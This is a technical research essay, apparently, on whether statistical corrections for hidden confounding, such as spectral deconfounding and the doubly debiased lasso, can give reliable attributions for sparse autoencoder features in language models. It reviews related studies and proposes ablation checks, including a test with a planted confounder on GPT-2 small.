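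This is far below what the theory requires, but the false weights would be tiny. If the units are otherwise independent and the topic has an effect of 1, the formula for b gives each unit a false weight of about 0.0006, compared with a standard error of at least 0.022 for 2,000 prompts. The danger is the units' combined effect, because together they could predict more than 99% of the variation in topic. The lasso has to handle that effect when there are more units than prompts.

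Rare firing also makes M = 1 unrealistic. The theory requires features to have similar variances, and scaling a rarely active unit to variance 1 makes its few nonzero values large. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, M is about 2 for a unit that fires at one strength on 1% of prompts, and about 5 for one that fires on 0.1%. The sparsity limit is divided by M³, so with 2,000 prompts, raising M from 1 to 2 lowers the limit from 4.6 to about 0.6, which is too low to allow even one active feature. The strength needed under the relaxed condition rises from 82 to about 230.

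Guo and colleagues also assume that E, the part of each feature that the confounder does not drive, is independent of the confounder. The political unit breaks this assumption because it varies among political prompts and never among the others. A topic that switches units on and off changes how much E varies, but in the linear model the confounder can only shift a feature's average.

### Densely active units

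*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies SAE units in Gemma-2-2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens. "Dense" here means active on many inputs, whereas a dense confounder affects many features. A densely active unit may or may not be connected to such a confounder.

To test whether these units were an artifact of SAE training, the researchers first removed the units' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no densely active units. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary units did not have this effect, so the dense signals come from the network's activations.

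Several groups of these units resemble the shared factors that a correction would target. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, and others respond to nouns, verbs and other content words. A researcher can measure these factors directly and adjust for them. Some middle-layer units stay active over long stretches of text and seem to follow its current subject. Steering them changed the subject of the model's output, but towards different ideas in different texts. For the strongest examples, a language model judged 2% to 5% of the outputs unclear when comparing them with passages from the same text, and 53% to 80% when comparing them with passages from other texts. Each unit's relation to topic therefore changes from text to text, so a single fixed loading cannot describe it.

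One pair of units reconstructed most of the first principal component, but the researchers could not readily interpret it. They explained fewer than half of the densely active units. A spike in this model therefore might not represent an identifiable confounder.

Densely active units also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, with one unit representing the positive values of a quantity and the other the negative values. If a behaviour depends linearly on that quantity, both units have nonzero coefficients, with opposite signs, so one mechanism takes up two of the few nonzero coefficients that the sparsity condition allows. The theory also assumes that what remains of a feature after subtracting its best linear prediction from the other features is independent of them. The pair violates this assumption because each unit must be zero whenever the other is active.

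### Dictionaries that mix correlated features

Correlations between features can corrupt the learned features before anyone computes an attribution. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) mixes correlated features when its L0, the average number of units active per token, is too low.

Their simplest test used five artificial features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, it added some of the first feature to the directions for the other four. When they made the correlations negative, the SAE subtracted some of the first feature instead.

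Training mixes features because mixing improves reconstruction. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Researchers who choose the SAE with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. Raising L0 to the right value later in training did not fully repair the features.

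The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of mixing. They trained SAEs with 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. Mixed directions share components, so their similarity should be higher. The average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few units also performed best at an L0 of around 200. In a brief search of public SAEs, they found that L0 values below 100 were very common. The similarity measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, since it changed little over a wide range of L0 in one of the models.

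A correction for hidden confounding cannot undo the mixing. Suppose a network represents concepts A and B along directions a and b, and only B affects the outcome, with Y = B. The SAE learns a + 0.3b as its direction for A and b as its direction for B. To reconstruct the activation Aa + Bb, the first unit must have strength A and the second must have strength B − 0.3A (assuming this is positive). The outcome is then

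Y = 0.3 × (first unit) + 1 × (second unit).

The first unit has a true coefficient of 0.3 even though concept A has no effect on the outcome. This regression has no hidden confounder, so even a perfect correction for confounding would return 0.3. Steering the first unit would also change the outcome, because doing so adds some of b. The coefficient is correct for the unit, and the error is attributing it to concept A, the unit's label.

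Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixing helps explain disappointing results from steering with SAEs. Mueller and colleagues found similar side effects at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. Mixing could still have contributed at 0.1, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that even small correlations cause mixing when L0 is too low.

Dense confounding and reliable dictionaries also have conflicting requirements. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that its training algorithm recovers the true features if they rarely occur together, and identifies a critical level of co-occurrence for recovering all of them. A topic that affects thousands of features makes the confounding easier to detect and remove, but also makes those features occur together more often.

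### Features that influence one another

Including features from several layers in X creates another difficulty, because earlier features help cause later ones. Suppose feature A in layer 5 activates feature B in layer 10, and B produces a refusal. If X contains both, A's true coefficient is zero because A has no effect while B stays fixed. Ablating A would still prevent the refusal, so a researcher relying on the correct coefficient would miss a feature that the network uses.

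The theory allows features to affect one another if each has direct links to only a few others. The number of links per feature, s, must be far below n/(M² log p). With 2,000 prompts (n), 16,384 units (p) and M = 1, this limit is about 206. An early feature that directly drives 300 later ones would exceed it. Taking all the features from one layer at one token position avoids this problem, but leaves more routes to the output unrecorded.

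### Few active features or many

The correction treats dense effects as confounding, so it is suited only to behaviours that depend on few features. Some behaviours meet this condition. Sun and colleagues found a pair of units in Gemma-2-2B that regulates how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Ablating the pair had a far larger effect than ablating individual units chosen at random. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers froze a normalisation step, which suggests that the pair acts mainly through that step. In Zhu and colleagues' study of medical models, fewer than 1% of attention heads strongly affected the error under study.

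Other evidence suggests that information is spread across more features. Mueller and colleagues found that each concept was usually spread over about ten SAE units. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that ranked highest by both of their measures, at least 73% of the model's True/False answers stayed the same. The beliefs in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* needed dozens of principal components, and more when the hidden states were harder to infer. These findings mostly concern where information is stored, and a network may use only part of it. But they make it risky to assume that five or fewer features produce a behaviour.

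Sparsity is much more plausible for a good SAE dictionary than for raw activations. A mechanism that reads one direction in activation space has a single nonzero coefficient if the dictionary contains that direction, but may have thousands if X consists of neurons.

Even with a good dictionary, a behaviour can be sparse on each prompt but not across the dataset. If there are 50 kinds of toxic reply and each depends on a different five units, the regression has 250 nonzero coefficients. For a dictionary of 16,384 units with M = 1, the sparsity limit reaches 250 only at about 5.9 million prompts. Narrowing the outcome to one kind of toxic reply would make the assumption more reasonable but would leave fewer positive examples.

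When effects are widely distributed, the method's errors depend on how the features vary. Suppose a behaviour depends equally on m uncorrelated units, each with variance 1, and their combined contribution also has variance 1. Each coefficient is then 1/√m. With 2,000 prompts, noise of variance 1 and a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 tests, a coefficient must be about 0.105 to reach significance. The test would therefore usually miss the individual units once m exceeded about 90, even without trimming. Collecting more data could reduce this problem.

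More data would not help if the contributing units also rise and fall together. Their joint effect would then lie along a dominant direction, as in the two-worlds example, and the correction would classify it as confounding. The belief representations may be such a case because much of their information is in the leading components. If a network used them through many small weights, the corrected coefficients could all be close to zero, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the original attributions were artefacts.

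## Checking corrected attributions by intervention

If the doubly debiased lasso estimates a coefficient of 0.3 for a unit, raising that unit by 1 while leaving the other features unchanged should raise the outcome by about 0.3. Researchers can run this experiment on a neural network, while geneticists and economists can seldom run the equivalent on the systems they study.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a check, or even applied spectral deconfounding or the doubly debiased lasso to a network's activations. The closest work uses related tools on text embeddings, which are vectors a network computes to represent whole documents.

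### Lasso on features of text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use a plain lasso to find text features that predict an outcome. They train an SAE on text embeddings, regress the outcome on its units, and adjust the penalty until a chosen number of units, such as 20, have nonzero coefficients. A language model then describes each selected unit, for example as "asks a question directly to the reader". A language model also marks which new texts fit each description, and a second regression tests whether the descriptions still predict the outcome.

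The researchers tried this on the click rates of headlines, the ratings of restaurant reviews and the parties of congressional speakers. Of 60 descriptions, 45 were significant after correction for multiple tests, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. This is good evidence that the associations persist in new texts of the same kind, but not that they are free of confounding. In the headline data, a website had randomly shown each reader one of several headlines for the same article, so differences between readers cannot explain the results. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, and the regression still has to separate the effects of those differences.

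*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends the method to confounders that the researcher has labelled. For example, speeches that mention national parks predict a politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed across states, although parks are not a partisan issue. The paper's main method groups the texts by the labelled variable, subtracts each group's average from both the units and the outcome, and gives texts in rare groups more weight. It then runs the lasso.

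They tested the method on summaries of congressional bills in which they had planted differences for it to find. When the relevant topics were rare, the method scored 0.53 for agreement with the planted differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain lasso scored 0.23, and a language model that was given examples of the true differences scored 0.68. When a difference reversed direction between two periods, the method did no better than the plain lasso. A variant that gave every unit a separate effect in each period did better (0.58 against 0.36).

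Domain experts also rated the new method's descriptions of real data as more helpful (3.1 versus 2.5 out of 5). This comparison covers only five descriptions from each method and two experts per dataset, so it is weak evidence.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot correct for covariates the researcher leaves out. The trim transform is meant for that case. Because the SAE is fixed before the lasso runs, a researcher could apply the transform in the same step as subtracting group averages.

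### Adjusting for topic, language and source

SAE units can also serve as the variables to adjust for. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) simulated a treatment and an outcome for each of 18,331 newsgroup posts. Both depended on whether the post was about computers, and the true effect of the treatment on the outcome was 2. They hid the topic and tried to recover the effect from the text alone. The table gives averages over 100 simulations.

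| Adjustment | Bias | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0% |
| Matching posts with similar SAE units | 0.036 | 91% |
| Double machine learning on SAE units | 0.048 | 0% |
| Double machine learning on raw embeddings | 0.187 | 0% |

The SAE units clearly encoded much of the topic. But matching achieved its good coverage by discarding all but 0.29% of the treated posts. Double machine learning kept all the data and removed about two thirds of the bias, yet none of its intervals contained the true effect, because they were narrower than the remaining bias. The doubly debiased lasso has the same weakness when there are many samples relative to features.

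A harder test used 62,007 European laws with up to five topics each. Double machine learning on SAE units reduced the bias only from 0.286 to 0.132, and the outcome model failed to converge. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some combinations of topics had too few treated or untreated documents to compare.

If the researcher knows the confounder and has labels for it, erasing it from the embeddings is simpler. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, use a method called LEACE. It finds the matrix P that changes the embeddings x as little as possible while removing every linear association with the labels c:

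minimise E‖Px − x‖² subject to Cov(Px, c) = 0.

In one multilingual search task, the share of documents whose counterpart in another language ranked first rose from 0.18 to 0.83. Unobserved confounders stay in the embeddings, and Fan and colleagues note that erasing the observed ones could increase or decrease the bias from the others.

In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) come closest to spectral deconfounding, because one of their methods removes the leading principal components without using labels. They searched Swiss court summaries in three languages and measured how often a document's counterpart appeared in the top ten results. The rate rose from 0.49 with the original embeddings to 0.90 after they removed one component and 0.97 after they removed two, which matched erasure with language labels. Removing 22 or 23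 components lowered it to 0.88, presumably because some of those components carried content.

The same method failed on another combination of data and network. For descriptions of US Supreme Court cases from three sources, the two leading components captured 87% of the linear information about the source in one embedding model and 27% in another. After the first component was removed from the second model's embeddings, a probe could still predict the source as accurately as before. Both models had the same documents and confounder, so whether a confounder dominates the leading components depends partly on the network. Researchers would need to check this for each model, which Kiepura and colleagues could do only because they had labels for the source.

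None of these studies estimates which features a network uses. Their outcomes are clicks, ratings, simulated effects or search results, so ablating a unit in a network could not confirm or refute their coefficients.

### Moving many features at once

In the two-worlds example, the 99 doubtful features are idle in World 1, so raising each of them by 1 at the same time doesn't change the outcome. In World 2, the same intervention changes the outcome by about 0.98. Raising only one of the features by 1 changes the outcome by at most 0.0099 in either world.

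When the outcome is noisy, as it is when the model samples its replies at random, a small effect takes far more replies to detect than a large one. Suppose this randomness gives the outcome a variance of 1. To detect an effect of 0.0099 with 80% probability at the 5% level, the researcher would need about 160,000 replies with the edit and as many without it. For an effect of 0.98, about 16 of each would be enough. A researcher who ablates features one at a time on a few hundred prompts would therefore detect no effect in either world.

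Replacing each of the 99 features with its average changes the outcome by roughly 1 on a typical prompt in World 2, but the change is downward on political prompts and upward on the others. The average change over a balanced set of prompts is therefore zero in both worlds and can't distinguish them. The researcher should either compare the changes prompt by prompt or shift each feature in the direction it moves when the topic is political. This means lowering any features that fall on political prompts, since raising them may cancel the effects of the rest.

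The natural groups to test are the ones that trimming affects most. A researcher could take a leading singular vector of X, leave out the features that the correction identified as important, and shift the others in proportion to their entries in the vector. If the outcome stays the same, it was correct to treat the shared pattern as confounding. If the outcome changes, the network uses the pattern, and the corrected coefficients leave out part of the mechanism. Repeating the test on each half of the group then shows how widely the effect is spread. In World 2, each half accounts for about half the effect, whereas if a single overlooked feature were responsible, one half would account for all of it.

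Group ablations are already common in interpretability, though for other reasons. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses them because zeroing removes a concept's influence completely only if it covers every unit that represents the concept. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies how a model sometimes corrects itself after a researcher has steered it off course. The study identified 26 SAE units associated with this behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B, and zeroing all of them substantially reduced how often the model retried its answer. As a control, the researchers ablated random units that fired about as often and as strongly, which barely changed the self-correction rate, from 3.8% to 4.2%.

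Random units are a weaker control for the two-worlds test because they do not vary together. Shifting 99 correlated features by 1 resembles the effect of a more political prompt, but the same shift in 99 unrelated features may produce a state the network never reaches on real text. A better control would be another group of features that vary together, such as those that respond to formality.

### What can go wrong with an intervention

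An ablation avoids hidden confounding but can mislead in other ways, so if it disagrees with a corrected coefficient, that is not necessarily evidence against the coefficient.

Edits can have side effects. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer SAE units to produce texts meant to differ only in one respect, such as civility, and plan to show them to readers at random. They warn that steering is "rarely 'surgical'" and is likely to change correlated features too. Random assignment makes the two groups of readers comparable, but the texts may still differ in more than civility, so they still need a statistical correction that adjusts for the rest of the text.

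They also asked a language model to rate the coherence of the steered texts from 0 to 3. After they removed invalid texts, the average ratings for different models and layers ranged from 2.25 to 2.59. Most outputs were therefore readable, but this does not show that the activations inside the network were normal.

Other parts of the network may make up for a missing feature. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". On average, the model scored the right name 3.73 higher than the wrong one. Ablating SAE units that responded selectively to particular names reduced this difference by 0.7. But with fifteen such units ablated at once, the model was still correct on 98% of the prompts. These units accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so plenty of information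 about the names could remain elsewhere.

Counting only wrong answers would have suggested that the units hardly mattered. The difference between the two names' scores is a better outcome measure for both ablation and regression, because it also captures changes too small to alter the answer. Munigety also found that more selective units tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56), though this comes from one small model and one task.

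A model can also compensate for an edit over the course of a reply. When Llama-3.3-70B corrects itself by restarting its answer, for example, it partly undoes the effect of the edit. The effect on the next token can then differ from the effect on the whole reply.

Erasing a concept can also remove other concepts. Researchers sometimes erase the direction a probe found and treat a drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that the network used the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this inference can fail even when the concept has its own feature that a probe could use with perfect accuracy.

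For example, suppose feature g records gender and feature m records profession, each as +1 or −1, and the two always agree in the probe's training data. The probe that separates the genders by the widest margin gives g and m equal weight. Erasing its direction replaces m with (m − g)/2, which is zero whenever the two agree. If a network used only m, its accuracy on those data would fall to chance. It would also become sensitive to gender, because the new value depends on g. Although the erasure is an intervention, the correlation between gender and profession determined what it changed.

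### Ablating features that a person judges irrelevant

In SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a person reads descriptions of the SAE units that most influence a classifier. The researchers then ablate the units that the person considers irrelevant to the task, so they don't use a probe to choose the direction.

They tested it on short professional biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, while the test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Because gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, no correction based on that data alone, including spectral deconfounding, could have separated the two, and the person's judgement supplied the missing information.

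For a classifier built on Pythia-70M, the person judged 55 of 67 influential units irrelevant.

| Version of the classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 random units ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| 55 neurons most important for gender ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| 55 units judged irrelevant ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% |
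| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

The gender units were shortcuts and not artefacts, because ablating them changed the classifier's predictions.

The neurons worked less well because those that mattered most for gender also helped predict profession. Ablating SAE units also had side effects. In a classifier built on Gemma-2-2B, ablating 43 units made the predictions nearly independent of gender but left accuracy for profession at only 76.0%. Retraining the final linear layer raised it to 95.0%, so most of the information about profession was still there, but in a form that the old final layer could not use.

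A critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, shows that the task was easier than it looked. Ablating ten units immediately after the embedding layer, where the network has processed only individual tokens, gave 85.6% accuracy on Pythia-70M. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on an early layer, without an SAE, gave 93.7%.

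The critique undermines the inference that SHIFT would also work for concepts that do not correspond to a few words, but it does not refute the causal claim, since the ablated units did influence the classifier. A comment on the post makes this distinction and adds that word deletion only works if the researcher already knows about the gender problem, whereas SHIFT can reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected. Any trial of a statistical correction should likewise include the simplest alternative, such as adjusting directly for a labelled topic.

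### A test with a planted confounder

A researcher could test whether the doubly debiased lasso helps in interpretability by creating the confounder. Statisticians do this routinely with simulated data. One simulation in *Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (2023) had 300 samples, 800 features and five hidden confounders, and four of the features affected the outcome through curved functions. The deconfounded method had a smaller error and selected far fewer features than the uncorrected one, but both selected many more than four. A test on a network would replace the simulated features with real activations.

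GPT-2 small on the name task would be a good first test case. Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that contribute most to performance on this task, and Munigety used patching to recover them in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

1. Record the SAE units at the last token of 2,000 prompts. The outcome is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one.
2. For each prompt, set a hidden driver H to +1 or −1 by a coin flip. Shift a chosen set of m units up or down with H, and let the network finish its computation.
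3. Add a fixed multiple of H to the outcome. The driver now reaches the outcome by a route outside the recorded units.
4. Without revealing H, score every unit with the plain lasso, the debiased lasso and the doubly debiased lasso. As a benchmark, fit a regression that includes H.
5. Ablate each unit on the prompts where it is active, to find out which ones really affect the outcome.
6. Count the false positives (units with high scores and no effect) and the misses (units with an effect and low scores). Use lists of equal length, since the plain lasso gives no confidence intervals.
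7. Repeat with m ranging from 5 to 2,000.

In theory, the correction should start to work once H shifts enough units. Suppose the units are otherwise independent with variance 1, and H shifts m of them by 1 and has a direct effect of 1. Each idle unit among those m then receives a false weight of 1/(m + 1). With m = 5, that is 0.17, at least five standard errors with 2,000 prompts and noise of variance 1, so even the doubly debiased lasso should report false positives. With m = 100, it is 0.01, well below one standard error. Real SAE units are correlated and mostly zero, so the actual threshold could be quite different, and finding it would be the main result of the test.

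Three variations would make the test more informative. The first leaves out step 3, so H makes the units correlate without confounding them. The correction should then make the estimates somewhat less precise but do no other harm. The second imitates World 2 by replacing the direct effect of H with a small real effect of each of the m units on the outcome. The doubly debiased lasso should miss these effects, and the test would show how badly. The third uses a network with random weights, to show how many units each method selects when the network has learned nothing.

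The test could also include Nava and colleagues' nonlinear method, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees and learns more slowly along the high-variance directions. They found that this removes confounding only when combined with a limit on fitting, especially early stopping. A researcher would therefore have to choose when to stop without knowing the true effects, much as the lasso requires choosing a penalty.

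A planted driver is a limited test because it shifts every unit by a constant amount, as the linear model assumes, while a real topic switches units on and off. If the correction fails this test, there is little reason to use it on activations. If it passes, the researcher should repeat the comparison with a natural confounder, for example by hiding the topic labels of real prompts and checking the results against a regression that includes the labels.

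### When corrected regression is still worth running

Even if interventions are the final check, skipping the regression and ablating every feature would take a lot of compute because there are so many features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that between about 10,700 and 31,100 SAE units per example received a nonzero attribution score. Ablating each one separately on 2,000 examples would take 21 to 62 million runs.

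Gradients are often a better way to narrow the list. Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of patching each unit, for all units at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. They found the estimates accurate except in the earliest layers, where the method underestimates effects and a slower version does better. Hidden confounding does not affect this method or other gradient scores. When the researcher has the weights and the outcome is a smooth function of the activations, such as the difference between two tokens' scores, corrected regression adds little.

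Correcting attributions for confounding is more useful when gradients are unavailable. A toxicity rating for a long reply depends on hundreds of randomly sampled tokens, and the researcher cannot differentiate through the sampling. Sometimes the researcher has only stored activations and outcomes from past conversations and cannot rerun the model. Correction also helps with rare behaviours, because producing enough examples for each ablation may take more work than analysing existing ones.

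In these situations the regression should only be used to shortlist units for intervention. Feldman and colleagues already do this, ranking SAE units by their coefficients in a series of lasso regressions and then steering the ones they choose. A version that allows for hidden confounding would trim the data and run a single lasso on half the prompts, keeping perhaps 50 units. The doubly debiased lasso would then estimate the coefficients of those 50 on the other half. If the model is available, ablating each of the 50 units on 2,000 prompts takes at most 100,000 runs, and a few group shifts along the leading directions can detect a mechanism that trimming has hidden.

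The researcher should also ablate a random sample of the rejected units, because the procedure would not otherwise detect units that were wrongly rejected. If none of 100 sampled units has an effect, probably fewer than 3% of all the rejected units have one. In a dictionary of 16,384 units, nearly 500 could still have been wrongly rejected.
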